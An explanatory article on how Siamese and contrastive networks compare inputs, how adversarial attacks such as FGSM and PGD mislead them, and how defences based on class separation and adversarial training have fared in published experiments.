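# Siamese and Contrastive Networks as Defences Against Adversarial Examples

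## How a Siamese network compares inputs, and how an attack misleads it

A Siamese network is a neural network that determines whether two inputs match. It runs both inputs through the same encoder, which turns each one into a list of numbers, and then measures how far apart the two lists are. These networks check faces, signatures and the marks on ballots.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Ordinary image classifiers are easy to fool this way. Researchers have proposed, on several grounds, that learning to compare inputs could make a model harder to fool. But a neural network also produces the comparison, so people can attack that too.

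### From two images to one decision

Take a passport photograph and a picture from a camera at a border gate. The encoder, f, maps the passport photograph x₁ to an embedding f(x₁), a list of perhaps 128 numbers, and maps the gate picture x₂ to f(x₂). The learned distance between the two pictures is

D = ‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖,

the ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance. If D is at or below a chosen match threshold, the system declares a match. Otherwise it rejects the pair.

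The two branches of a Siamese network are two passes through a single network with one set of weights, as the tutorial *Siamese Network* explains, although diagrams usually show two networks side by side. A system can therefore compute the embedding of the passport photograph once, store it, and afterwards run only the new picture through the encoder.

The Siamese design comes from a 1993 project at AT&T Bell Laboratories to verify signatures written on a pen tablet, with a record of each signer small enough (80 bytes) to fit on a credit card's magnetic strip. In *Signature Verification using a "Siamese" Time Delay Neural Network*, Bromley, Guyon and colleagues (1994) trained two sub-networks with identical weights on up to 7,701 pairs of signatures. The aim was for the two feature vectors to point in the same direction when both signatures were genuine and in opposite directions when one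 was a forgery. To check a new signature, the system ran one sub-network and compared its output with a statistical model of the signer's last six signatures.

A classifier with one output per person needs its list of people in advance. In *Learning a Similarity Metric Discriminatively, with Application to Face Verification*, Chopra, Hadsell and LeCun proposed a learned distance for cases where the number of categories is very large, the categories are unknown at training time, and each has very few examples. A border gate that compares faces with passport photos is such a case, because a classifier would need retraining for every new passport holder.

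### Training the distance

An untrained encoder has no tendency to place two photographs of one person close together. Training has to arrange that by lowering a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model currently is. Hadsell, Chopra and LeCun (2006), in *Dimensionality Reduction by Learning an Invariant Mapping*, introduced the contrastive loss for this purpose. With y = 1 for a matching pair, y = 0 for a non-matching pair and a margin m, one pair costs

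L = y·D² + (1 − y)·max(0, m − D)².

(Hadsell and colleagues number the labels the other way round and put a factor of ½ in front of each term. Nothing of substance changes.)

With a margin of m = 1, a matching pair at distance 0.4 has a loss of 0.4² = 0.16. A non-matching pair at distance 0.7 is 0.3 short of the margin, so its loss is 0.3² = 0.09. A non-matching pair at distance 1.2 has zero loss, so training does not push it further apart.

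Hadsell and colleagues liken this to a set of springs. One kind always pulls matching points together, and the other pushes non-matching points apart only when they are closer than m. Both kinds are necessary. With only the pulling springs, the encoder could reach zero loss by mapping every input to the same point.

The choice of pairs also determines which differences the distance ignores. In one experiment, Hadsell and colleagues trained on handwritten 4s and 9s, including copies shifted sideways by 3 or 6 pixels. When they labelled only images that were close pixel by pixel as matching, the embeddings fell into five clusters, one for each position. When they also labelled shifted copies as matching, those clusters disappeared and the copies of each image landed at almost the same point. An encoder learns to ignore the kinds of change that appear in its matching pairs, but an attacker can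 choose a kind that doesn't appear in them.

The main alternative to the contrastive loss works on three inputs at a time. Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, describe a Google face-recognition system whose training takes an anchor image a, a second image p of the same person and an image n of somebody else. The triplet loss is

L = max(0, ‖f(a) − f(p)‖² − ‖f(a) − f(n)‖² + α),

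with a margin α of 0.2. If the squared distance is 0.5 to the matching image and 0.6 to the non-matching one, the order is right but the gap is too small, and the triplet costs 0.1. Move the non-matching image out to 0.8 and the cost drops to zero.

Schroff and colleagues argue that this suits faces better, because the contrastive loss drags all pictures of a person towards a single point while the triplet loss lets them spread out. They did not run the comparison, so this is an argument and no more. They did find that the choice of triplets matters a great deal. Most random triplets already satisfy the condition and teach the encoder nothing, so they searched each batch for non-matching faces that lay awkwardly close to the anchor. (Picking the very closest ones early in training could backfire, and collapse all the embeddings to one point.)

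Many systems use cosine similarity instead of distance. This is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. If every embedding has length one, as in FaceNet, then D² = 2 − 2·cos, so the two measures rank all pairs identically and a threshold on one can be converted into a threshold on the other. Fixing the length also keeps distances between 0 and 2 and prevents the encoder from satisfying the margin just by making all its embeddings longer.

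### Two kinds of error

The system makes a false match when it accepts a non-matching pair, and a missed match (a "false non-match" in the biometric literature) when it rejects a matching one. The false match rate is the share of non-matching pairs whose distance is at or below the threshold, and the missed match rate is the share of matching pairs whose distance is above it. Raising the threshold reduces missed matches but increases false ones.

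At a threshold that caught 80% of forgeries, the best network from Bromley and colleagues at Bell Labs accepted 95.5% of genuine signatures. Its false match rate was therefore 20%, and its missed match rate was 4.5% (24 of 532 genuine signatures). Modern systems are held to far stricter standards. For a phone lock, *A Tale of Two Errors*, an explainer from the US standards agency NIST, suggests letting in a random stranger once in 10,000 attempts and turning away the owner once in 100,000.

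According to the same explainer, these rates apply only when people present themselves honestly. A false match rate of 1 in 10,000 for strangers who happen to pick up the phone doesn't show how often a deliberate attack would succeed, which also makes it harder to choose a threshold.

### Small changes that cause errors

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a classifier assign it a chosen wrong label. For every network and image they studied, they found a change that was hard to see. Random noise heavy enough to make handwritten digits barely readable still left a classifier right about half the time, while deliberate changes roughly a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

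Later networks have the same weakness. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes how a network can correctly name the animal in one picture but get it wrong in a second picture that a person cannot tell from the first.

To measure resistance, researchers have to limit how much an attacker can change an image, since an attacker who could redraw it completely would always succeed. The largest change allowed is called the perturbation budget, written ε, and its size is measured by a rule called a norm. The max norm (L∞) limits the change to each pixel to ε, while the L2 norm limits the Euclidean length of the whole change to ε. Robust accuracy is a model's accuracy on inputs attacked within a stated budget, so a robust accuracy figure means little if the budget isn't given.

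The simplest way to spend the budget takes one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, call it the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓL).

The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each pixel, the direction of change that raises the model's loss. FGSM moves every pixel by the full ε in that direction. Goodfellow and colleagues explain that such small changes do so much damage because their effects add up. If a unit sums n inputs with weights of average size w, changing each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by ε·w·n. With 10,000 pixels, an average weight of 0.1 and a change of 0.01 per pixel, the shift is 10. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, one FGSM step with ε = 0.25 (where pixel values run from 0 to 1) made one of their networks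 misclassify 89.4% of the images.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps and, after each one, moves the image back inside the budget if it has strayed out:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α·sign(∇ₓL)),

where α is now the step size and Π is the move back. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around the same image and found that it ended at nearly the same loss each time. They took this as a sign that attackers who rely on gradients alone will rarely do much better. It's good evidence, though it doesn't exclude some rare and much worse point that every run missed.

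### Pushing apart and pulling together

An attacker can mislead a comparison in two ways: by pushing a matching pair apart until the system misses the match, or by pulling a non-matching pair together until the system accepts it. The gradient attacks used to make a classifier give a wrong label work here almost unchanged. The attacker replaces the loss with D², then steps up its gradient to push the embeddings apart or down it to pull them together. If the two inputs are identical, D² is at its minimum and its gradient is zero, so the attacker has to start from a small random change. *Siamese networks for generating adversarial examples* (2018) describes a one-step attack of this sort, which uses FGSM to flip the label that a Siamese network gives to a pair.

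Whether an attacker wants to cause a match or avoid one depends on what the match triggers. In NIST's explainer, one person uses a mould of somebody else's fingerprint to unlock a phone, and another uses one to avoid being recognised and setting off an alarm. A match grants access in most examples, but *Detecting Homoglyph Attacks with a Siamese Neural Network* (Woodbridge, Anderson and colleagues, 2018) describes a system in which a match raises the alarm. The system renders file names as images and flags any that look too much like a trusted name, as svch0st.exe, with a zero in place of the letter o, looks like svchost.exe. To evade it, an attacker would need a name that still fools a person but whose embedding lies beyond the threshold.

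In *Beyond Decision Boundaries*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pursued both aims together by attacking a network that judges whether the same person made two ballot marks. The attack could change each pixel by at most 16/255, and the total change could have an L2 norm of at most 2.5. Accuracy fell from 95.4% to 38.6%, on test pairs where random guessing would be right about 50% of the time. Converted to cosine similarity, the average score for matching pairs fell from about 0.70 to −0.17, while the average for non-matching pairs rose from 0.04 to 0.23. After the attack, the network rated marks by different people as more similar, on average, than marks by the same person.

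The push had a much larger effect than the pull. This makes geometric sense, because an embedding can move away from its partner in almost any direction but must move in a specific direction to approach a stranger's. This is only one attack on one system, though, and the relative difficulty of the two aims may well differ elsewhere.

### What the attacker knows and can touch

Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025) uses "white-box" for an attacker with full knowledge of the system, who can compute gradients directly. A black-box attacker sees only answers to queries and must use them to estimate which changes help. In a transferred attack, an attacker without full access to the target builds a substitute model, attacks it, and submits the result to the target. This works because, as Szegedy and colleagues found, a change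 that fools one network often fools another, even one trained on different images.

Zhao and colleagues tried all of these on the ballot-mark network. Their query-only attack was weak, leaving accuracy at 91.9% despite using 428 queries per pair. Transfer from a substitute model brought accuracy down to 73.6%, and an attack that used the target's gradients directly brought it to 66.0%. The 38.6% came from a generator, a second network that altered each new image in a single pass. They describe this stage as black-box, but they had trained the generator with full access to the target's gradients. It is surprising that a single pass beat an attack that works on each pair individually. The most likely explanation is that the gradient attack, a variant of PGD that uses an image-generating model to guide its changes, suited the task poorly, so a well-tuned PGD could probably bring accuracy below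 66.0%.

In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows which defence is in place and designs the attack to defeat it. If a defender adds a Siamese network to check a classifier's answers, for example, an adaptive attacker looks for a change to the input that makes the classifier give a wrong answer and also passes the Siamese network's check. Adaptive attacks matter most for judging a defence, because a real opponent who learns how the defence works will change their method.

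A comparison has two inputs, and an attacker may be able to alter either or both. At a border gate, an impostor usually controls the query, which is the new picture. The stored reference can also be vulnerable. Somebody might submit a doctored photograph when applying for the passport, and the Bell Labs design would have stored the reference on a card that the customer carried. Zhao and colleagues altered both images in every pair.

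An attacker who can change both inputs may need to move each embedding only half as far as one who can change a single input. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and a matching pair is 0.4 apart. An attacker who can change only the query has to move its embedding by more than 0.1 to break the match. An attacker who can change both inputs can break it by moving each embedding slightly more than 0.05 in opposite directions. Robustness claims therefore need to include which inputs the attacker could alter, as well as the perturbation budget.

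### Adversarial training

The best-known defence is to train on attacked inputs. Mądry and colleagues write it as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where θ stands for the model's weights, δ for any change within the budget, and E for the average over the training data. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, to find the most damaging change to this input. The outer minimum is the defender's, to find weights that keep the loss low even so. In practice, each round of training runs PGD against the current model, updates the weights on the attacked inputs, and then starts again with fresh attacks, because the old ones no longer fit the new weights.

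Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried a faster version that used FGSM instead of PGD. It cut their digit classifier's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error between 86% and 90%, so the benefit came from training on the worst changes, not from seeing altered images in general. With PGD, Mądry and colleagues reached a robust accuracy of more than 89% on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, against attackers with full access. Those figures date from 2017 and are now only of historical interest.

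If training could solve the inner maximisation problem exactly, a low loss would guarantee that no change within the budget succeeds. PGD only approximates the maximum, so robust accuracy measured with it is an upper bound, and a better attack may find a lower value. NIST also points out that most defences in this field are supported by experiments rather than proofs, and may fail when attackers improve.

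For a Siamese network the min-max recipe needs some adjustment. The loss now belongs to a pair or a triplet, and someone has to decide which of its members to attack. There is also disagreement about whether attacked inputs are needed at all. Researchers have offered five views of how comparison might protect a model:

- A loss that packs each class tightly and leaves wide gaps between classes should be protection enough, because a small change to an input then can't carry its embedding across a gap.
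- A learned distance resists attack only if its training included attacked pairs or triplets.
- Contrastive pretraining, in which a model learns from unlabelled images by matching altered copies of the same image, can supply robustness before anyone provides labels.
- Comparison works best as a check on another model's answer, by testing whether an input really resembles the class that the other model gave it.
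- Only a proof counts, since without a mathematical bound on how far the distance can move within the budget, a stronger attack may always turn up.

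## The view that well-separated classes resist attack

On this view, adversarial examples exist because an ordinary network leaves different classes close together in its embedding space. A small change to an image moves its embedding only a little, but if a cat's embedding sits right beside those of dogs, that is enough to change the predicted class. Training should therefore pull each class into a tight cluster and push the clusters far apart, so that an attacker has to move the embedding a long way. The argument depends on the assumption that moving the embedding farther requires a larger change to the image.

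The contrastive and triplet losses already pull images of the same class together and push different classes apart. If this separation does make attacks harder, a learned distance gives some robustness without the extra computation of generating attacked images during training. Most defences that rely on this argument are classifiers. They compare a new image with stored examples, or with one central point per class, but they use the same kind of learned distance as a Siamese network.

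### DunDi: triplets and a store of reference images

Cui, Xi and colleagues (2019), in *DunDi*, define the robustness of a classifier at an image x as the size of the smallest change that alters its label:

r(x) = min ‖δ‖ such that x + δ gets a different label from x.

On this view, r(x) is small because images lie close to the decision boundary, where the label changes, and triplet training should move the images away from that boundary.

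Their encoder is an image classifier with its last layer removed and two new layers added, which output an embedding of 128 numbers. They trained it on 360,000 triplets with the loss

L = 1 − sigmoid(d_an − d_ap),

where d_ap is the distance from the anchor to the matching image, d_an is the distance from the anchor to the non-matching one, and the sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If d_ap is 1 and d_an is 3, the sigmoid of 2 is about 0.88 and the loss is 0.12. FaceNet's triplet loss reaches zero once the gap exceeds a margin, but this one keeps falling as the gap grows.

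DunDi classifies an image by comparing it with stored, labelled reference images, with 20 per class in the recommended setting. It first compares the new image with 3 references from each class and keeps the 5 classes with the highest total similarity. It then compares the image with all 20 references from each of those 5 classes and chooses the class with the highest total. With ten classes, this takes 130 comparisons instead of 200.

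On clean images, the best DunDi models matched an ordinary classifier on MNIST, at 99.05%, and beat one on CIFAR-10, by 93.3% to 89.7%. Averaged over four attacks, DunDi models correctly classified 94.39% of attacked images on MNIST and 88.91% on CIFAR-10. The attacks were FGSM, two versions that repeat it in smaller steps, and JSMA, which finds and changes the most influential pixels.

These high figures are hard to interpret. Cui and colleagues attacked each of the 10,000 test images once with each method, and tested every model on the resulting 40,000 images. They don't say which model they attacked to make these images or what perturbation budget they used. They also don't report an ordinary classifier's score on the same images, so there is no baseline for the 88.91%. A single fixed set of images can't have been aimed at all six of their MNIST models, so most of the models, and quite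 possibly all of them, faced attacks transferred from another model.

The CIFAR-10 results also suggest this. DunDi models classified 80.7% of images correctly after one-step FGSM, but 94.0% after a version that continued well past the point where misclassification usually begins. When an attacker uses the target's own gradients, extra steps should lower accuracy further. If the extra steps had instead tuned the images to the quirks of some other network, accuracy could easily be higher after the longer attack, as it was here.

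### Prototypes at several depths

Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*, tested the idea against attacks that used the defended model's own gradients. They give each class a prototype, a point in the embedding space that stands for the class and moves during training. For an image of class y with embedding f, and k classes with prototypes w₁ to w_k, their prototype conformity loss is

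L = ‖f − w_y‖ − (1/(k − 1)) · Σ_{j≠y} ( ‖f − w_j‖ + ‖w_y − w_j‖ ).

The first term pulls the embedding towards its own prototype. The terms in the sum push the embedding away from the other prototypes and push the prototypes apart. Mustafa and colleagues add these terms to cross-entropy, the standard classification loss.

They applied the loss at several depths because they wanted classes to be separate throughout the network, not only at the end. In a 110-layer image network, they applied it near the output and at two intermediate stages. At each intermediate stage, a small auxiliary branch converted the features into a shorter list of numbers, on which they computed the loss. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose from 13.6% with the loss near the output only to 20.7% with one intermediate stage added and 27.2% with both. Applying the loss at the first layer alone gave no robustness and cut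 clean accuracy to 74.3%.

The table gives their main results against PGD with ten steps and ε = 0.03, where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 90.8% | 0.01% | 72.7% | 0.2% |
| With prototype conformity loss | 90.5% | 27.2% | 71.9% | 25.9% |
| With prototype conformity loss and adversarial training | 91.9% | 46.7% | 68.3% | 36.1% |

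The rise from almost nothing to 27.2% is a real improvement against this attack. But separation did not replace adversarial training, even in Mustafa and colleagues' own comparison. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.02, their loss alone reached 39.3%, Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training alone reached 48.5%, and the new loss with adversarial training reached 58.5%. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the new loss reached 19.9% alone and 39.8% with adversarial training, whereas Mądry and colleagues had reported more than 89% at the same ε. Ten steps of PGD is also a fairly light test, and later retests with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four strong attacks, measured lower robustness for these defences than first reported.

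Mustafa and colleagues' figures also show that a transferred attack can make a defence look much stronger than it is. Without adversarial training, their CIFAR-10 network classified 76.4% of images correctly when the attack came from a different network, but 27.2% when the attack used the network's own gradients. DunDi's 88.91% should probably be compared with the 76.4%.

A simpler loss fixes the class centres before training begins. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, call it the Max-Mahalanobis centre loss:

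L = ½‖f − μ_y‖².

The centres μ all lie at distance 10 from the origin, spaced so that the smallest angle between any two is as large as possible. The encoder only has to bring each image close to its class's centre. Pang and colleagues adapted their attacks to the new loss. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, a network trained with this loss kept 24.8% accuracy under 50 steps of PGD, compared with 3.6% for ordinary training. With adversarial training added, the new loss reached 53.5% or 55.0%, depending on which version of PGD generated the training images. Adversarial training with the ordinary loss reached 47.8% and 53.9% respectively, so the new loss added only about one point in the second case.

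Centres in random directions gave 18.4%. Most of the gain over ordinary training therefore came from packing each class tightly around some fixed point, and less from spacing the points as widely as possible.

### Why a wide margin is not enough

A large margin, meaning a wide gap between the closest embeddings of different classes, protects a classifier only if something also limits how far a small change to the image can move the embedding. For example, multiplying any encoder's output by ten makes every distance between embeddings, including the margin, ten times as large. But each image still has the same nearest prototype, so every attacked image gets the same label as before and the network is exactly as easy to fool.

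Mustafa and colleagues' Proposition 2 includes this second quantity as λ, the greatest distance from the centre to the edge of the region of embeddings that an attacker can reach from one image within the budget. If the closest examples of different classes are more than 2λ apart, the proposition guarantees robustness, because the regions around them can't overlap. For instance, the classes are safe with λ = 1 and a margin of 3. Multiplying the embeddings by ten raises the margin to 30 and λ to 10, so their ratio doesn't change. The proposition takes λ as given, but λ depends on the encoder, and training can change it along with the margin.

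The prototype conformity loss contains nothing to keep λ small. With two classes whose prototypes are 5 apart, an embedding that lies 1 from its own prototype and 4 from the other has a loss of 1 − (4 + 5) = −8. Multiplying every distance by ten lowers the loss to −80, with no gain in robustness. DunDi's loss has the same weakness. In the earlier example, scaling up the distances from 1 and 3 to 10 and 30 cuts the loss from 0.12 to about two billionths. In practice, normalisation layers inside the network and finite training time probably limit how far the distances grow.

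Fixing the scale prevents that shortcut. Pang and colleagues set the centres in advance, and FaceNet gives every embedding length one. Even then, a small change to an image can move its embedding too far. Suppose two images of different classes differ by 10 in the L2 norm, and their embeddings are 15 apart. If the embedding moves at an even rate between the two images, an attacker has to change the first image by about 5, half the distance to the second. If nearly all the movement happens within 0.5 of the first image, a change of 0.5 is enough. The loss is the same in both cases, because training computes it only at the two images. Pushing the classes further apart only increases the distance the embedding has to cover between the same two images.

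Pang and colleagues' results show that attackers can find small input changes that move an embedding a long way. With ten classes, the class centres are about 14.9 apart, so an embedding that starts at its own centre must move about 7.5 before another centre is nearer. PGD could change each pixel by at most 8/255, yet it reduced accuracy from 92.7% to 24.8%.

Adversarial training helps with this problem by pulling the embeddings of attacked images back towards the right prototype. This shrinks λ, at least for the attacks included in training, which would explain why the prototype conformity loss and the Max-Mahalanobis centre loss both did much better when combined with adversarial training. The other option is to set a mathematical limit, called a Lipschitz bound, on how fast the embedding can move as the input changes. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) builds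 this bound into the training of classifiers of this type.

### A test on networks that already separate their classes

If separating the classes were enough to resist attack, many ordinary networks would already be robust. When training continues long after a classifier has stopped making mistakes on its training images, the embeddings of each class shrink towards a single point, and the angles between these points become equal and as large as possible. Researchers call this neural collapse, and some had suggested that it helps against attacks.

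Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this view in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*. They trained two kinds of image network until neural collapse appeared, then attacked the training images with ten steps of PGD at ε = 8/255. Random noise of similar size hardly disturbed the arrangement of the embeddings, but the attack reduced accuracy to 0%. It moved the embeddings to almost exactly the direction of another class's centre, rather than scattering them in the empty space between classes.

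This is strong evidence against the simple form of the argument. Su and colleagues attacked the training images, where the classes were best separated, and the attack still succeeded every time. The result therefore cannot be explained by neural collapse being weaker on new images than on training images.

After adversarial training, by contrast, clean and attacked training images formed the same well-spaced arrangement, and a classifier that picked the nearest class centre was robust too. Separation can therefore accompany robustness, but robustness doesn't require it. Networks trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that balances accuracy on clean images against stability under attack, were robust without showing neural collapse.

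### Separation without adversarial training since 2023

Some researchers still rely on separation alone. Mygdalis and Pitas (2023), in *Exploiting One-Class Classification Optimization Objectives for Increasing Adversarial Robustness*, trained networks to enclose each class in a small sphere. They tested these networks only with transferred attacks, to rule out false robustness from gradients that are useless to an attacker. Transferred attacks do rule this out, but they don't show how the networks would perform against an attacker who knows the model. On transferred PGD images from CIFAR-10, their method scored 65.1%, against 61.6% for the prototype conformity loss. This 3.5-point lead is weak evidence of how the method would perform under a direct attack, given how far the prototype conformity loss's score fell once attackers used its own gradients.

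*3D-ANC* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies class separation to point clouds, which describe a solid object as a set of points in space. It gives a classifier the evenly spaced class directions of neural collapse from the start, and adds a loss that pulls each object towards its class average and away from the nearest other class. The paper reports that, for one network, average accuracy under five standard attacks rose from 27.2% to 80.9%. Adversarial training reached 28.6%, but it used examples from only one of the five attacks.

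This would be a serious counterexample to the rescaling argument if those attacks came close to the worst case, but there are reasons for doubt. The system also deletes outlying points before it classifies an object, so the new geometry is not its only defence (though such a filter on its own raised accuracy only to 31.4%). Protection also varied between attacks, with accuracy at 84.3% under a 100-step gradient attack but only 28.4% under an attack that restricts the direction in which each point moves to preserve the object's shape. Point clouds may behave differently from photographs, but after Su and colleagues' result it seems more likely that some of the standard attacks failed to find errors that existed.

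Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Class-Conditional Activation Regularization (CCAR)*, go further in separating classes and report a much less favourable result. They give each class its own block of coordinates in the embedding (5 of the 512 on CIFAR-100) and penalise any activity outside it. They prove that no change to the embedding smaller than a certain margin can alter the label. Because this "certified" margin is measured in the embedding rather than the image, multiplying the embedding by ten would also multiply the margin by ten. In their experiments on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the method beat ordinary training under random noise and one-step FGSM, but did only about as well as ordinary training under 20 steps of PGD. They conclude that the geometry does not resist attacks that take repeated steps.

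Other recent work accepts the same diagnosis but also trains on attacked images. *Nearest Neighbor Projection Removal Adversarial Training* (2025) describes overlap between classes as a significant cause of vulnerability. Its method removes the part of each embedding, clean or attacked, that points towards its nearest neighbours in other classes. Zarei Sabzevar, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *A Study on Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Prototypical Learning*, also push prototypes apart, but they train the encoder on both clean and attacked images and let only clean images move the prototypes. They judge that earlier geometric defences tend to be weaker than the best defences when the attacker has full access to the model. They attribute this to unstable prototypes, which attacked images had helped to position, and to separate parameters for prototypes and classifier weights.

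## The view that the distance must be trained on attacked pairs

Hadsell and colleagues trained their encoder to ignore sideways shifts in handwritten digits by including shifted copies in its matching pairs. On this view, an encoder will likewise keep an attacked image close to the original only if its training included matching pairs of the two. Pushing clean classes apart is no substitute, because it doesn't control where the encoder places an attacked image.

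The hard part is choosing which changes to include. Adversarial training uses PGD to find damaging ones, but running it afresh for every pair makes training several times slower, so a faster method is tempting.

### Pairing an image with a noisy copy

Wang, Gao and Qi (2016), in *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples*, treat an adversarial example as a disagreement between a model and a person. They describe both as an encoder followed by a simple decision. The model's encoder gives a distance d₁ between two images, and the person's perception gives a distance d₂. In an adversarial example, d₂ between the original and the altered image is tiny and the person's label stays the same, but the model's label changes. A model whose d₁ is small wherever d₂ is small should therefore resist attack.

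Their theorems also indicate that a single unnecessary feature can make a classifier vulnerable. A person reading a handwritten 0, for instance, ignores the background pixels. If a model's distance depends on those pixels, an attacker can move the image far under d₁ without moving it under d₂.

Nobody can compute d₂ directly, so Wang and colleagues assume that a small change to the pixels also looks small to a person. Their method, Siamese training, takes an image x and a copy x′ with a little random noise, passes both through the same network, and penalises the distance between the outputs of a middle layer, ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖. Because every pair is a matching pair, nothing in this penalty pushes different images apart, and the network's ability to distinguish classes has to come from its training as a classifier.

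On CIFAR-10, against FGSM with a budget of 10/255, Siamese training raised accuracy from 20.9% to 66.0% without lowering accuracy on clean images. On MNIST at the same budget, where the undefended network already scored 91.5%, Siamese training reached 92.8% and adversarial training 95.6%. Wang and colleagues gave no figure for adversarial training on CIFAR-10, because the existing version didn't work with their network's normalisation layers.

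The 66.0% is probably due more to the weakness of FGSM than to the robustness of the network. Adversarial training scores only about 45% on CIFAR-10 against PGD at a smaller budget, and it would be surprising if training on random noise did better. Goodfellow and colleagues also found that training on random noise barely helped a digit classifier.

Training on random noise does little to protect against attacks because only a small part of the noise lies in any one direction. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose the embedding reacts strongly to a change in one direction and not at all to others. On average, a random change has only 1/3,072 of its squared length in that direction, so it typically moves the embedding about 55 times (the square root of 3,072) less than an attack of the same length in that direction. The penalty on noisy copies can therefore be close to zero while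 the embedding remains highly vulnerable to that attack.

### Pairing the outputs for clean and attacked images

The obvious remedy is to replace the noisy copy with an attacked one. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, did this for the logits, the scores that a classifier computes for each class just before it converts them to probabilities. For a batch of m images xᵢ and their PGD-attacked copies x̃ᵢ, the loss is

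L = J + λ · (1/m) · Σᵢ ‖f(xᵢ) − f(x̃ᵢ)‖²,

where J is the usual classification loss on both sets of images, f gives the logits, and λ sets the strength of the pairing. The added term is a Siamese comparison in all but name.

Supporters of this view reasoned that adversarial training leaves out some useful information. It gives a photograph of a cat and its attacked copy the same label, but every other photograph of a cat has that label too. The label therefore doesn't indicate that the attacked copy resembles its original more than it resembles the other photographs.

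Pairing raised robust accuracy from 93.2% to 96.4% on MNIST and from 44.4% to 46.9% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Its larger gain on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, was the one that attracted attention. Adversarial training alone reached 3.9% there, and logit pairing reached 27.9%. The ImageNet attacker tried to cause a particular wrong label, with a budget of up to 16/255 and at most ten steps.

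A control experiment in the same paper gives reason to doubt the explanation. To separate the effect of pairing from that of attacked images, Kannan and colleagues paired clean images at random. Most pairs came from different classes, so the loss pulled together images that a contrastive loss would push apart, yet measured robustness on MNIST and SVHN was still high. They suspected that the network was learning to produce smaller logits, and penalising logit size directly improved the MNIST results again.

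If mismatched pairs help about as much as matched ones, the learned similarity can't account for the whole benefit. Smaller logits can also make a network's gradients less useful to an attacker without removing any adversarial examples, which is known as gradient masking. Researchers later broke logit pairing with stronger attacks, and *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018) is one of the papers on how it made weaker attacks fail.

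The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that the method also departs from Mądry and colleagues' min-max recipe by including clean images in the loss and by training on attacks that aim for a chosen wrong label. The second change matters more, because an attacker who will accept any wrong label has an easier task than the attacker the network trained against.

### Triplets with an attacked anchor

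Logit pairing pulls an attacked image towards its original but has no term that pushes it away from the wrong class. Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2019) added such a term in *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness*. They had plotted the embeddings of attacked images and found that, in an undefended network, an attacked image of a truck that was misclassified as a bird lay in the middle of the real bird images. After adversarial training or logit pairing, most such images still lay inside the wrong class.

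Their method, triplet loss adversarial training, repeats four steps:

1. Run PGD on a training image to get an attacked copy a′, which serves as the anchor. PGD maximises only the classification loss here, because including the triplet loss would cost too much time.
2. Pick another clean image of the same class at random as the positive, p.
3. Search a batch of clean images from other classes for the one whose embedding is closest to that of a′, and use it as the negative, n.
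4. Update the network's weights to lower the combined loss.

For one triplet, the combined loss is

L = CE(a′) + λ₁·max(0, D(a′, p) − D(a′, n) + α) + λ₂·(‖h(a′)‖ + ‖h(p)‖ + ‖h(n)‖).

CE is cross-entropy, h is the embedding from the layer just before the logits, and D is one minus the absolute value of the cosine between two embeddings. The middle term is the usual triplet loss with an attacked anchor, and the last term keeps the norms of the embeddings from growing large.

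The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. For the last column, the attacker ran 20 steps of PGD from 20 random starting points and needed only one of them to succeed.

| Training | Clean | PGD, 1 start | PGD, 20 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.14% | 45.72% | 45.21% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 89.79% | 48.50% | 45.98% |
| Triplet loss adversarial training | 86.21% | 51.59% | 50.03% |
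| The same, with a random negative | 81.02% | 49.94% | 45.55% |
| The same, with a clean anchor and an attacked positive | 86.19% | 49.70% | 49.15% |

A gain of almost five points over adversarial training is worth having, though half the attacks still succeed. The gain was smaller on MNIST and Tiny ImageNet. On MNIST, accuracy under an attack with 20 starts was 96.79%, compared with 93.87% for adversarial training. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, accuracy under attack was 20.47%, compared with 19.25% for adversarial training, and clean accuracy fell from 44.77% to 40.89%. A later retest with AutoAttack found that accuracy on CIFAR-10 was lower than the 50.03% first reported.

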